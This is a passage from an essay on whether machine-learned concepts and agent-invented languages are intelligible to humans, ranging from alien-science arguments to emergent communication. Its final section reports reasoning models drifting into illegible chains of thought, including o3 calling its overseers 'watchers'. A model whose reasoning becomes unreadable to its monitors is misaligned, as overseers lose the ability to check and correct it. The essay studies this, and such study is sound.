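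Edward's chess child and Wolfram's automata support unsurveyability, since the words are familiar and each step is easy, but the whole is hard to grasp. Better players can take in the forced mate as a whole, but nobody, human or machine, can take in an irreducible process except by going through it. If Deutsch's argument succeeds, there are no concepts that another mind could understand but humans could never learn. There could still be untranslatable terms that we have yet to learn, and reasoning too long for anyone to survey in a lifetime. None of these arguments gives a reason to expect illegible text, because a machine could write a clear English sentence about a concept far beyond us.

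The chemists could get some evidence about which limit they had met by giving the students who failed to learn "K" unlimited time, notes and colleagues. If the students then did better and began to predict labels without calculating, the problem was probably length. If only their arithmetic improved, they might lack a concept.

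## Whether different minds would arrive at the same concepts

Even if some concepts are too hard for people, a machine might have little use for them. The machine chemist studies the same materials as human chemists, and studying them might lead any successful investigator towards the same ideas. Most of the older writing on this possibility is about extraterrestrials, because anyone hoping to exchange radio messages with another civilisation has to decide what the messages could be about.

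### One world, one science

The astronomer Carl Sagan thought that the messages could be about science and mathematics, since both civilisations live in the same universe. *Could we communicate with extraterrestrials?* (2016), a blog post about a paper by the philosopher André Kukla, sets out this argument in three steps:

1. The laws of nature are the same everywhere.
2. So human science and alien science will share some content.
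3. The shared content will give the two sides enough common ground to communicate.

Kukla accepts the first step but denies that the second follows. Neither civilisation knows every scientific truth, and the truths they know may not overlap. Kukla thinks we have no idea how likely it is that the two sciences don't overlap. Since the probability that they overlap and the probability that they don't add up to 1, he concludes that we can't call an overlap likely.

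The blog post replies that modern physics deals with things of every size, from particles to galaxies, so people have studied something on the same scale as whatever the aliens study. If both sciences work well enough to support technology, each must have got something right about things on that scale. This reply is even stronger for the machine chemist, because people choose its samples and check its predictions.

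Two sciences can deal with the same things successfully and still have different concepts. *Are Advanced Civilizations Likely?* (2011), a book chapter about the search for extraterrestrials, warns against confusing an overlap in performance with an overlap in content. Ancient astronomers put a motionless Earth at the centre of a rotating sphere of stars. For navigation, their system remained as good as those of Copernicus and Newton until long after Newton's death. So two captains could have reached the same harbour with quite different ideas of what a star was. To show that different minds will share concepts, we need a reason to think that few other concepts would work as well.

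### Minsky's argument from simplicity and cost

Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, offered two such reasons in *Communication with Alien Intelligence* (1985). He argued that aliens would think enough like us to converse with us, provided they wanted to cooperate. He called his arguments "very weak", but they are more definite than the appeal to a shared universe.

Minsky's argument from sparseness is that very simple processes have few alternatives. To test this, he and his student Daniel Bobrow began to work through all possible Turing machines, simple abstract computers that each follow a finite set of rules, starting with those that had the fewest rules. Among the first few thousand, some machines stopped at once, many erased their input, and most of the rest soon repeated the same steps forever. Every machine that did anything interesting repeatedly made a string of symbols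 one symbol longer. Minsky regarded this as a seed of counting. He expected machines that did something similar but not identical to counting to be far more complicated and to appear only much later in the search. Any mind that evolved by trying simple processes first would therefore find ordinary counting long before it found a similar alternative.

Minsky adds that arithmetic is hard to change only slightly. Suppose we decide that 139 and 145 are the same number. Their difference, 6, must then be zero, so 4 plus 5 makes 3. This system has uses in mathematics, but it is useless for keeping track of sheep. If we leave out the number 4 and say that 2 plus 2 is 5, we also have to change the properties of every other number, and we end up only giving the old numbers new names.

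The argument from economics starts with the limits on every mind's time, space and materials. A scene with 50 features has about a quadrillion (2⁵⁰) subsets of features. A mind that treated each subset as something new would never meet the same thing twice, so it could learn nothing from experience. A mind does better to group features into objects that stay much the same over time. It also needs some idea of cause, to work out which of its actions will change what, and some idea of the resources a problem will take, to decide which problems are worth working on. Minsky admits he can't prove there is no other way to do this, but says nobody has proposed one of comparable power.

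This is a good reason to expect any scientific machine to count, distinguish objects and look for causes, but a weaker reason to expect that we will understand the rest of its science. Minsky accepts that sparseness must fail at some point, because complicated things can have many variations. He also limits the argument to fairly early stages of mental evolution, and allows that the concerns of much more advanced minds might be unintelligible to us. "K", a weighted sum of forty thousand properties, is the kind of complicated idea that could have countless close variants.

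Which ideas are simple also depends on what a mind is made of. A Turing machine needs a long list of rules to store forty thousand weights and add up the products, while a neural network does something like this at every layer. A search through small networks might therefore find useful ideas in a different order from Minsky's search. Minds that share arithmetic may still use it differently. Wittgenstein's wood-sellers multiply correctly but price their wood in a way that makes no sense to us.

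### Different senses and different questions

Rescher, the philosopher who named the one-world argument, rejected it in *Extraterrestrial Science*, an essay in the same 1985 collection as Minsky's. He describes science as an interaction between nature and the beings who investigate it. Inquirers who asked the same question would get the same answer, but their bodies, surroundings and interests determine which questions they ask. Porpoises might develop an excellent theory of moving water but no crystallography, and creatures that lived like moles might never think of optics.

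One objection is that common problems lead to common solutions, as when dolphins and fish evolved similar shapes because both have to swim. Rescher replies that the inquirers don't face the same problems, because they have different equipment and live in different places. *Are Advanced Civilizations Likely?* makes the same point with examples from biology. Crabs and salmon both live in water but look nothing like each other, and some bacteria thrive in hot springs that kill fish.

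Rescher (1987), in *The Anthropomorphic Character of Human Science*, says that an alien science could differ from ours in its formulation, subject matter and concepts. A strange notation might be illegible only until someone learned it. A science focused on hydrodynamics, as a porpoise's might be, would deal with a subject that people already understand. Only a difference in concepts would make alien terms untranslatable. Even then, Rescher thinks that aliens might just be able to teach us their science from the ground up, although they could hardly explain it in our terms. This is close to Kuhn's distinction between learning a language and translating it.

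Rescher's examples rely heavily on the senses animals are born with, but scientists extend theirs with instruments. In an interview with the astrophysicist Ethan Siegel, the particle physicist Daniel Whiteson argues that instruments extend our senses less than we suppose, because we convert their readings back into things we can see or hear. His examples, reported in Siegel's *Why aliens might not "speak physics" the same way we do*, are infrared telescope images, which astronomers shift into visible colours, and gravitational waves, which they play as sounds. A machine doesn't need to do this. It can take in the raw numbers from an infrared detector as easily as those from an ordinary camera, and would have no particular reason to treat either as a picture.

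Siegel still expects alien physics to be equivalent to ours, in the way that Werner Heisenberg's matrices and Erwin Schrödinger's wave equation are two mathematical forms of the same quantum theory. Whiteson objects that infinitely many theories fit any finite set of measurements, just as infinitely many curves pass through any finite set of points. But he doubts that a theory that couldn't be mapped onto ours would match our most precise experiments to many decimal places, though he knows of no proof that this is impossible.

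Two sciences with the same instruments could still differ because their practitioners have different interests. In *What If Aliens Don't Actually Do Science?*, Whiteson and the cartoonist Andy Warner point out that people brewed beer and forged good swords for thousands of years without knowing why their methods worked. They still wanted an explanation, and many societies made one up, such as a god of fermentation. Whiteson and Warner think this wish to explain things is the most important thing for us to share with aliens, and that we can't know in advance whether we do. A machine that its developers reward only for correct predictions might find methods that work without looking for explanations. People could use those methods, but there might be no explanation for them to understand.

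### Human concepts in a chess program

Researchers have no alien science to test these arguments against, but they can look inside machines such as AlphaZero, which learned chess without human games. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022) examines whether the system acquired the concepts that human players use.

Their main method was to train probes. They took about 100,000 positions from a database of human games and used a conventional chess program to score each position for a human concept, such as king safety. They then fed each position to AlphaZero's network, recorded the activations at one layer, and looked for a weighted sum of them that reproduced the scores. If the sum also worked for other positions, information about king safety was easy to read from that layer. They repeated this for many concepts, each layer, and copies of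 the network saved at different stages of training. Many of the concepts were much easier to read from the trained network than from the untrained network or the bare description of the board.

Researchers tried to reproduce AlphaZero's own estimate of who was winning from human concepts alone. Early in training, a count of the pieces accounted for most of the estimate, and the piece values that best fitted the network were close to those in beginners' books, where a knight is worth about three pawns and a queen about nine. Subtler concepts such as mobility and king safety became important later. Beginners learn chess in roughly the same order. But AlphaZero's openings developed differently from those of human players, who at first nearly always advanced the king's pawn and came to use other first moves over the centuries. AlphaZero began by trying every first move and then narrowed its choice.

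This is better evidence for convergence than any argument about aliens, because AlphaZero could not have copied the value of a queen from us. But a probe can only find a concept that someone has thought to look for, so the results show that AlphaZero had many of the concepts human players have, not how many others it had. Several of the same researchers have since taught grandmasters chess concepts from AlphaZero that were new to them. A probe also shows only that information is present, and the network may not use it as a player would. Chess is also a human invention. Under its rules a queen can move in eight directions and a knight can jump, so anyone who wants to win will soon notice that the queen is worth more. Nature doesn't come divided into pieces and squares, so convergence in chess may not extend to science.

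### A pendulum with unfamiliar variables

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Automated discovery of fundamental variables hidden in experimental data*, started from videos of several moving objects, which are closer to nature before people divide it into variables. They trained a neural network to predict the next frames of each video after compressing information about the present frames into a narrow layer. They then measured how many numbers that layer needed to estimate how many variables describe the object's state.

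In one experiment, researchers used a program to find variables that describe the motion of several objects. One was a double pendulum, a rod that swings from a pivot with a second rod swinging from its end. Physicists describe its state with four variables, the angles of the two rods and the speeds at which those angles are changing. The program first estimated that about 4.7 variables were needed. The researchers then had it use exactly four, and it predicted the motion well. Two of its variables corresponded loosely to the angles. The researchers could not identify the other two, although they compared them with speeds, energies and various combinations of known quantities. Each time they restarted the program, it needed the same number of variables but produced different ones.

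Variables can look strange and still be translatable. Let *a* and *b* be the angles of the two rods. Someone could instead describe the rods by *u* = *a* + *b* and *v* = *a* − *b*. Neither *u* nor *v* is the angle of a rod, but together they give both angles, because *a* = (*u* + *v*)/2 and *b* = (*u* − *v*)/2. More complicated mixtures work too, as long as the original angles can be recovered from them. If the program's four numbers determine the state of the pendulum, then some function converts them into the physicists' four, even if it is too complicated for anyone to write on a page.

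Siegel's expectation that an alien physics would be equivalent to ours could therefore be true without helping us much. The program's physics is equivalent to ours in that sense, yet the researchers could not say what half of its variables meant. The variables also changed with every restart, which counts against the idea that the world leads every successful learner to the same concepts. The world determined how many variables there were, but chance strongly influenced which ones the program used. Minsky might answer that the program had no reason to prefer simple variables because it was not penalized for using complicated ones. A scientist does have a reason to prefer simple variables if she has to remember them, teach them and use them again for other pendulums.

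Later work supports part of that answer. Fu, Liu and Tegmark (2025), in *Do Two AI Scientists Agree?*, trained many copies of a neural network on standard mechanics problems, with different random starting weights, and compared the theories the copies learned. When the copies had seen only a few simple systems, they could fit the data with different theories. As the researchers added more kinds of system, the theories became more alike, although some copies still settled into separate groups. The researchers built the networks to learn the two kinds of theory that physics textbooks already use for mechanics, so the experiment could not have produced a wholly foreign one. The results do suggest that fewer theories can explain many kinds of system than can explain a single one, such as a pendulum.

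### The claim that models' representations converge

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that as neural networks become more capable, their internal representations become more alike, even if one network learns from images and another from text. The name refers to Plato's allegory of prisoners in a cave who see only shadows of the things outside. Images and text are like shadows of the same world, and the hypothesis is that good models learn to represent that world.

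Researchers can't directly compare the activations of two networks, because the first number in one network's list of activations has nothing to do with the first number in the other's. But they can compare which things each network represents as similar. Huh and colleagues took 1,024 captioned pictures from Wikipedia. For each picture, they found the ten others that an image model represented most similarly, and for its caption, the ten others that a language model represented most similarly. They then counted how many of those ten captions belonged to the ten pictures. Better language models matched the image models more closely. Huh and colleagues also compared 78 image models with one another and found that the ones that did well on many tasks resembled each other more than the weak ones did.

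They gave three reasons to expect this. A model that has to do many tasks has fewer possible solutions, larger models are more likely to find the best solution, and training favours simple solutions. The last reason is very similar to Minsky's sparseness.

The best match between pictures and captions scored 0.16 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match, which means that on average fewer than two of the ten neighbours were the same. Random choice would score about 0.01, so the models clearly had something in common. Huh and colleagues acknowledged that they didn't know whether 0.16 was strong agreement obscured by noise or poor agreement. They also noted that people design AI systems with human abilities in mind, which might itself make the systems more alike.

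Tests since then have given mixed results. *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models* (Edamadaka, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared nearly sixty models of molecules, materials and proteins. Some of the models take strings of letters as input, and others take the positions of atoms in space. Their representations were substantially alike, and the models that predicted better agreed more closely with one another. This is the most relevant evidence for the machine chemist. But the agreement held for inputs similar to the ones the models had trained on. For very different structures, nearly all the models produced representations that contained little information, and the agreement that remained was mostly due to this shared lack of information.

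Two papers from 2026 question the original measurements. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić showed that common measures of similarity can rise just because networks are wider or deeper. When they corrected for this, by shuffling the data to find the score a pair of networks would get by chance, much of the apparent convergence in overall structure disappeared. The networks still agreed about which items are close neighbours, but not about how close they are. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues repeated the comparison of pictures and text with far more items. Among about a thousand pictures, the nearest neighbours of a picture of a heron may be the few other birds, but among millions there are many herons, and a model has to make finer distinctions to pick the same ten as another model. Agreement fell substantially as they added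 items, and the agreement that remained reflected broad categories more than fine detail.

These corrections matter for science because a new scientific concept is usually a fine distinction. Agreement between two models about which glasses are K is much stronger evidence that they share concepts than agreement about how to separate birds from bridges.

### Translating by shape alone

If two minds arranged their concepts in the same way, people could in principle translate between them without a dictionary. Engineers already do something like this with human languages. A program can analyze a large body of text and represent each word as a list of a few hundred numbers, called a word vector, based on the words that appear near it. Words that occur in similar contexts, such as "cat" and "dog", get similar vectors. If we treat each vector as a point in space, the whole vocabulary forms a particular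 shape.

If we represent words as points, three English words might lie at distances of 2, 3 and 4 from each other. If three Spanish words have the same distances, we can turn one triangle until it lies on top of the other and see which words match, without knowing any Spanish. If all the distances were 3, however, the triangles would fit in six ways, each giving a different dictionary. The method therefore depends on the points being arranged irregularly. Real vocabularies have a good chance of being irregular enough because they contain many thousands of words.

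Conneau, Lample and colleagues (2018), in *Word Translation Without Parallel Data*, applied this idea to word vectors from Wikipedia. Their program rotated the English vectors until a second network could no longer distinguish them from the Spanish ones. It then used the closest pairs of words as a rough dictionary to improve the rotation, and repeated the process. It found the right translation for about 82 per cent of the English test words in Spanish, but for only about a third in Chinese.

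The method assumes that speakers of the two languages talk about similar things in similar proportions. Søgaard, Ruder and Vulić (2018), in *On the Limitations of Unsupervised Bilingual Dictionary Induction*, tested this by using texts from a different field for each language, such as parliamentary debates for one and medical documents for the other. The method then failed almost completely, even for languages as close as English and Spanish. It also did badly with languages such as Finnish, whose words change form much more than English words do. Rescher's porpoises and moles would be a harder case, because they would differ in much more than what they talked about.

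*Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) extended the technique from words to whole passages. Many AI systems turn a passage into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that a search program can find other passages with a similar meaning. Each embedding model has its own system of numbers. The paper's program, vec2vec, learns to translate between two such systems from a set of embeddings from each, without being told which embeddings come from the same passage. Its training requires that translated embeddings be indistinguishable from genuine ones, that passages close together stay close together, and that translating there and back return the original embedding.

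For the best pairs of models, the translated embedding pointed in nearly the same direction as the true one, with a similarity of up to 0.92, where 1 is a perfect match. The program could also match each of more than 8,000 shuffled embeddings to its correct partner. It did less well with a model trained on pictures and captions. *mini-vec2vec* (Dar, 2025) later got comparable results with a single linear transformation, which suggests that the models' embeddings differ by little more than a rotation.

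Jha and colleagues present this impressive result about text embeddings as support for a stronger version of the convergence hypothesis. But the models all learned from very large collections of human writing, much of it probably the same, and the researchers tested them on the same kind of writing. Models trained this way could produce embeddings that can be matched whether or not the writing describes the world accurately.

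### What people would have to share with whales

Animal communication is a harder test, because whales haven't learned from human writing. Sperm whales exchange short patterns of clicks called codas. Sharma, Gero and colleagues (2024), in *Contextual and combinatorial structure in sperm whale vocalisations*, analysed nearly 9,000 codas and found that the whales combine variations in rhythm, tempo and other features. These findings describe the structure of the codas but not what any of them means.

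*A Theory of Unsupervised Translation Motivated by Understanding Animal Communication* (Goldwasser, Gruber and colleagues, 2023) examines whether anyone could translate whale signals without examples of correct translations. It assumes a large collection of signals, a set of candidate translators, and some way to judge how plausible an English sentence is as something a whale might communicate. A wrong translator will eventually produce an implausible sentence, such as one about the whale's bicycle, and we can reject it.

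A simplified calculation shows why this might work. Suppose there are *N* candidate translators, a bad one gets a fraction *e* of the signals wrong, and each wrong translation has an independent chance *a* of being recognisable nonsense. The probability that a bad translator gets through *m* signals without producing recognisable nonsense is (1 − *ae*)^*m*. Eliminating nearly all the bad translators requires *m* to be somewhat larger than ln *N* / (*ae*), where ln is the natural logarithm. With a trillion candidates and *a* and *e* both equal to 0.1, about 3,200 signals would leave less than a one per cent chance that any bad translator survived. Doubling the number of candidates would add only about 70 signals.

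The number *a* stands for everything that we and the whales have in common. If we have no idea what a whale might sensibly say, then no translation counts as nonsense, *a* is zero, and no amount of recording will help. We do have some idea, since whales breathe air, look after their calves and hunt squid. The method relies on a version of Davidson's principle of charity, with plausibility in place of truth. The theory also assumes that at least one candidate translator is correct. If the whales have a concept that no English sentence expresses, none of the candidates is correct, and the method will choose the least absurd one.

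We could judge whether a translation was plausible more easily with the machine chemist than with a whale, as long as the machine's reports were about films and furnaces. We would reject a translation in which it had heated a sample to minus 400 °C, because nothing can be that cold. But we don't know what would be absurd to say about K. The codes that artificial agents invent for their own tasks raise the same difficulty.

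### Agreement because of the world, or because of the data

Two minds may share a concept because the structure of the world led them both to it, because they learned from the same source, or because they were built in the same way. Most of the evidence about machines can't separate these explanations. Language models learn from human text, and image models learn from photographs that people chose to take, often of things they thought worth captioning. If such a model shares our concept of a dog, the human influence on its training data is enough to explain why.

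Networks can also form matching representations because of how they learn, rather than because of what the world is like. *Proof of a Perfect Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Ziyin and Chuang, 2025) analyses a simplified type of network that can be studied exactly. It proves that two such networks with different sizes and different training data will end up with the same representations, apart from a rotation, if both learn by the standard training algorithm. Most of the solutions that perform equally well do not have matching representations, but the algorithm finds the ones that do. If something similar is true of large networks, their agreement may partly result from the algorithm, and a mind that learned in another way could do the same tasks with other concepts.

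*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares networks that each produce a single image, such as a skull. Some came from an open-ended process in which people picked images they liked and the program varied them, while others learned the finished image by standard training. Both kinds produced the same picture, but their internal structure was very different. In the first kind, changing one weight might open and close the skull's mouth, while in the second, a similar change tended to distort the whole picture. Only the first kind had anything we would call a concept of a mouth.

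AlphaZero and the molecular models are less likely to have copied their concepts from humans. AlphaZero trained without human games, but humans supplied the rules and the definition of winning. The molecular models learned mostly from structures and measurements, but chemists chose the molecules and described each one as a set of atoms of known elements. Since the models received "carbon" and "oxygen" as inputs, their results can't show whether they would have discovered the elements themselves. The double-pendulum program received only video, with no rules or list of parts, and it produced the least familiar concepts of the three. One pendulum is too little evidence for a general rule, but we would expect this pattern if human concepts in machines came largely from human descriptions of the task.

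Even if the convergence hypothesis is right and better models become more and more alike, they could all be moving towards concepts that we don't have. Vision is one of the few areas where researchers can check this directly. Linsley, Rodriguez and colleagues (2023) compared image-recognition networks with recordings from the part of a monkey's brain that responds to objects. For years, networks that named objects more accurately had also predicted these recordings better, but they found that among the most accurate networks, further gains in accuracy went with worse predictions. A network's judgements can also become more like ours without the network reaching them in a more human way. Gokce and Schrimpf (2025) trained more than 600 networks under controlled conditions and found that larger ones continued to become more like people in which images they confused, while their match with brain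 recordings levelled off.

The chemists could try to distinguish between the explanations by building two new machines. One would learn from published tables of density, hardness and melting point, and the other from raw detector signals that no chemist had labelled. If the second machine also relied on something like density, that would be good evidence that density is hard to do without. If both machines sorted materials into K and not-K, the chemists would have reason to think that K was a real division in nature and not an accident of one machine's training. They would still have to find out whether they could learn K themselves.

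## Languages that machines develop among themselves

If the chemists' two new machines had to share a furnace, they would need a way to exchange information about their samples. The chemists could make them use English, or give them a few meaningless signals and reward both whenever the work went well. Researchers have run small experiments of the second kind for decades. They call the result emergent communication, a code that artificial agents develop because they earn a reward for solving a task together.

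### A game with four objects

The philosopher David Lewis described the basic set-up, a signalling game, in 1969. A sender sees a red circle, a red square, a blue circle or a blue square, and sends one of four symbols, @, #, % or &. A receiver sees only the symbol and picks one of the four objects. If it picks the object the sender saw, both score a point.

At first both agents act at random, and the receiver is right one time in four. Suppose the sender happens to send % for the red square, and the receiver picks the red square. After a success, each agent becomes slightly more likely to repeat its choice, so % is more likely to work for the red square next time. Over many rounds, the agents usually settle on a code with a different symbol for each object.

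There are 24 such codes (4 × 3 × 2 × 1), and all of them achieve a perfect score. Which one the agents end up with depends on early chance. In that sense the code is arbitrary, but once the agents share it, neither can gain by changing it alone.

An observer who sees both the objects and the symbols can work out the code quickly. Her first observation leaves 6 of the 24 codes, a second object leaves 2, and a third leaves 1, because the last symbol must go with the last object. If the objects appear at random, this takes a little over four rounds on average. But if she sees only the symbols, and all the objects are equally common, she can never rule out any of the codes.

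The agents could also build each signal from parts. Suppose they have only two marks, *a* and *b*, and send two marks for each object. There are again 24 perfect codes, and in 8 of them one mark stands for the colour and the other for the shape. With four colours, four shapes and four marks, there are about 21 trillion perfect codes (16 × 15 × 14 and so on), and only 1,152 of them have this structure. An observer would much prefer one of these, because she could then understand signals for objects she had never seen, but agents that earn points only for success have no reason to prefer them.

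In early experiments with neural networks, Kottur, Moura and colleagues (2017) had one agent question another about an object that only the second could see. There were 64 objects, which differed in colour, shape and style. When the answering agent had plenty of symbols, it ignored the questions and gave each object its own symbol. This worked for familiar objects but failed for new combinations of colour, shape and style. The questioner began to ask about one attribute at a time, and the answerer to reply with its value, only after the researchers limited the answerer to four symbols and removed its memory of earlier turns.

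### Translating a message by the belief it produces

Some agents exchange lists of numbers and may never send exactly the same list twice, so an observer can't compile a dictionary. In *Translating Neuralese* (2017), Andreas, Dragan and Klein instead took the meaning of a message to be what a listener who knew the code would come to believe about the speaker's situation. They collected phrases from people who had played the same games as the agents, and worked out what a listener would believe after hearing each phrase. The best translation of a message is the phrase that produces the most similar belief.

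For example, a message might leave the receiver certain that the object is red but unsure whether it is a circle or a square. "The red one" would be a perfect translation because it produces the same belief. "Okay" would be a bad translation, even if people said it constantly in the same situation, because a listener would learn almost nothing about the object from it.

Like choosing among candidate translations of whale signals, this method can only pick the nearest phrase in its collection, but it also measures how near that phrase is. If every phrase people could think of were far from the message, that would be some evidence that the message was untranslatable, although a longer phrase might still match it. The chemists could try this with "K" by comparing what a second machine expected of a sample after receiving "K" with what it expected after receiving each of their proposed definitions.

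### Whether these codes have a form of life of their own

Some recent papers describe emergent codes in terms that recall Wittgenstein. He argued that no one could have a language that nobody else could possibly understand, because nothing would distinguish using a word correctly from only seeming to. Zhang (2026), in *The Efficiency Attenuation Phenomenon*, replies that two agents with their own code form "a novel intersubjective community", and that success at their task is a public test of correct use. Zhang also supposes that nobody could map such a code onto human language.

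These two claims are in tension. If success at the task is public, people can also observe it and use it to learn the code, as the second agent did.

In Zhang's experiment, two agents move around a grid of 25 squares and must reach the square with the treasure at the same time. Each sees its own position and the treasure, but not the other agent, and can broadcast one of four symbols at every step. Pairs that developed their own code took about 29 steps on average, while pairs with a fixed code designed by Zhang took about 43. Zhang concludes that the agents' thinking does not have the form of a language, but the experiment doesn't show that a machine's language could be unintelligible to humans.

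However, the task doesn't require communication. An agent that can see the treasure can walk to it in at most eight moves and wait there for its partner. Pairs that needed 29 steps had learned the task badly, and the difference between the codes may only reflect how each affected learning. The reported entropy of 2.6 bits is also impossible, because the maximum for four symbols is 2 bits. The code was partly decipherable, since a simple program could guess an agent's situation from its symbol 58 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent by chance.

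In *Emergent Language as an Approach to Conscious AI*, Wu and Xiao (2026) have a better case for calling their agents' signals "linguistic practices". Each agent has private information that its partner needs, so the agents have to communicate. Each also receives an echo of its own message, and the agents learned to detect when the echo differed from what they had sent. This is a modest version of something Wittgenstein thought important, a difference between a right and a wrong signal that matters to the sender. The researchers could still measure what the messages were about, which was mainly the sender's own state.

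It is reasonable to call these codes language-games, since Lewis's sender and receiver are very like Wittgenstein's builder and his assistant. But the argument for an unintelligible machine language requires a practice that no human could join, and anyone could take over as the receiver after watching a few rounds. These codes are better evidence for the opposite view, because people can learn them even though they contain no human words.

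These languages are also tiny, and researchers chose what they were about. If they described materials with forty thousand measurable properties, an observer could see every sample and every symbol and still not know which properties mattered.

### Agents that start with English

Language models start with a language that people can read, so experimenters can observe how they depart from it. In *GlossoGen*, Stengel-Eskin, Sander and colleagues (2026) had pairs of models treat an imaginary cube-shaped alien. One agent could see the alien's symptoms and apply treatments, and the other had the instructions. Every character they sent used up time. In some runs, the agents could also discuss their performance between rounds without using up time.

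When the agents had a limit of 2,000 characters, they wrote English and nearly always succeeded. With only 150 characters and time for discussion, the leading commercial models developed codes that looked less and less like English. In one run, GPT-5.4 sent "@L12gA" to tell its partner to sound a gentle tone near all six faces for 12 seconds, starting from the left, and let it fade. Claude Opus 4.7 used "TONE6lg12 bell-ring" for the same treatment. Agents could often understand new combinations of the parts, so they had not simply memorised a list.

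The paper calls these languages incomprehensible to humans, but its main evidence is a measure of how poorly an older language model predicts the text. No one tried to learn the codes. With the translation beside it, much of "@L12gA" is easy to follow: L is left, 12 is the number of seconds, g is gentle, and A is presumably "all".

When the researchers replaced one agent with a newcomer, the newcomer did better the more earlier rounds it had seen, though some codes were much harder to learn than others. Newcomers also asked their partners about unfamiliar terms, with messages such as "P7?". Even a weaker model that never developed a code itself could partly learn one. In the terms used here, the codes are translatable but illegible to someone with no prior exposure to them. The researchers had written out every symptom and treatment in English beforehand, so English could express everything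 the agents had to talk about.

On 15 September 2026, *The Guardian* reported on a more open-ended study, saying that AI agents were creating dialects that people struggle to follow. The study came from Emergence, a New York laboratory that had already built a simulated world for agents. Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026) explain in *Emergence World* that most tests of agents last minutes or hours, while the effects that interest them may take weeks to appear. For the language study, Emergence followed eight small populations of agents over days and weeks. Baronchelli (2026) writes in *Sharp transition towards shared vocabularies in multi-agent systems* that nobody told the agents to invent expressions or rewarded them for it.

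They did so anyway. One agent, based on an Anthropic model, wrote of "a paper that ate three cold hands and got more honest each time". "Cold hands" had become a term for independent reviewers, so the sentence seems to mean that three reviewers had checked the paper and each check improved it. In another world, "the ledger remembers" meant that past actions would count against you. ČT24's *AI agenti si při komunikaci tvoří vlastní zkratky, kterým vědci často nerozumí*, a Czech television report on the story, adds that the conversations became harder for people to follow the longer the agents worked together.

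Some sentences were harder to interpret. An agent based on a DeepSeek model wrote that "demurrage plus oral memory equals a valve that can't be ghosted". Demurrage is a charge on idle wealth, but the agents used the word in their own way. The Taiwanese outlet NOWnews reports that the researchers have not fully worked out what the sentence means. They may be missing context from the agents' earlier conversations, or the sentence may have no definite meaning. Baronchelli notes that some of the jargon had no clear referent.

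The study is a preprint, and Emergence ran each world only once, so we can't tell how reliably such expressions appear. It also doesn't show that the agents invented a new language. Baronchelli has studied shared conventions for twenty years and does not find them surprising. In a 2006 model, he and his colleagues showed that very simple agents could agree on a name for a thing without a leader, by meeting in pairs and proposing names. He and Damon Centola later found the same in groups of people who had to name a face.

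Groups that mixed different language models developed less slang, according to a later account from Northeastern University summarised in *AI agents are developing odd dialects humans struggle to follow* (Downes, 2026). One possible reason is that copies of the same model have the same associations, so a metaphor that one produces comes easily to the others.

A familiar word can also acquire a local use. In July 2026, agents in some of OpenAI's evaluations found a message board they could share. According to Baronchelli, words such as "HOLD" and "VETO" acquired practical force there. Any English speaker can read "HOLD", but whether it is an order or a remark depends on what the other agents do when they see it, as with Wittgenstein's "Five slabs!"

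### Chains of thought that people can't read

Two agents that share a code have a reason to stay intelligible to each other, but a model writing a chain of thought has no other agent that needs to understand it. Developers often reward the model only for its final answer, so training can change the chain of thought in any way that does not make the answer worse.

In 2025, Arun Jose gave 14 models graduate-level science questions. Ten were reasoning models, which had been rewarded in training for reaching correct answers, often after long chains of thought. An AI judge scored how illegible each chain was. Six of the ten were Claude models from Anthropic, and their chains stayed readable. The other four, DeepSeek-R1, R1-Zero, QwQ and Qwen3, sometimes wrote text that the judge found illegible, especially late in a chain, but always returned to normal language for the answer. The model that DeepSeek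 trained further to make R1 almost never wrote such text, which suggests that the further training caused the illegibility.

In one reasoning chain, R1 was working out how many products a reaction of bromobenzene could give. It began in ordinary English, later wrote "benz Sibelius" where the correct term was "benzyne", and eventually produced strings of unrelated words in several languages before giving a clear answer.

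Jose tested whether the illegible text helped QwQ by cutting its reasoning chains off where they became illegible and making the model answer at once. The number of wrong answers rose by 36 per cent. But the cut also removed any readable text that came later and gave the model less time to work, so the result doesn't show that the illegible words carried information. Jose also took 100 answers to each question and found almost no relation between a chain's legibility and whether its answer was correct. If QwQ had discovered a better language for science, the illegible chains should have led to correct answers more often.

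The strangest published chains of thought come from OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model released in 2025, which wrote phrases such as "disclaim disclaim synergy customizing illusions". Readers have still worked out what some of its odd words mean by comparing passages. For example, o3 often wrote "watchers" for the people overseeing it.

#### Mixing languages

Reasoning models also switch between human languages. A model may start a counting problem in English, write a sentence in Chinese about which multiples of 60 to check, and finish in English. *Language Mixing in Reasoning Language Models* (Wang, Lange and colleagues, 2025) tested models in 15 languages and found more mixing in harder problems and in scientific and technical subjects. Mixing was most common when the question was in neither English nor Chinese. The final answers mostly stayed in the language of the question.

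*The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning* (2025) compared models at different stages of training and found that they mixed languages most after the stage that rewards correct answers. Wang and colleagues restricted the writing systems that models could use in their reasoning. When some models had to reason about Hindi questions in the Latin alphabet, their accuracy rose by 44 to 115 per cent. This is probably because they were trained on far more text in that alphabet, not because Hindi can't express certain ideas.

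Models may reason better when they leave a few words untranslated. *Pushing on Multilingual Reasoning Models with Language-Mixed Chain-of-Thought* (2025) trained models to reason about Korean questions in English but to leave names, quotations and key terms in Korean. These models did better than models that reasoned only in Korean or only in English. Translating a whole question into English can introduce errors, especially when the question depends on Korean culture. A bilingual scholar might keep a foreign term in her notes for the same reason, and another bilingual scholar could read those notes.

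Newer models still mix languages. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.3-Codex (2026) reports that 0.55 per cent of the tokens in the model's reasoning were in non-Latin scripts, compared with 0.016 per cent for GPT-5. The foreign words often made sense in the English sentences around them.

#### Whether weaker models can follow stronger ones

A chain of thought may be in good English and still leave out steps that a reader needs. Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, tested this with machine readers. They collected about 84,000 chains from 12 open models, on problems in mathematics, science and logic. They then gave two much weaker models increasingly long openings of each chain, starting with the first few per cent, and had them finish the problem each time. A chain scored well if it helped the weak model reach the right answer throughout,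 not only at the end.

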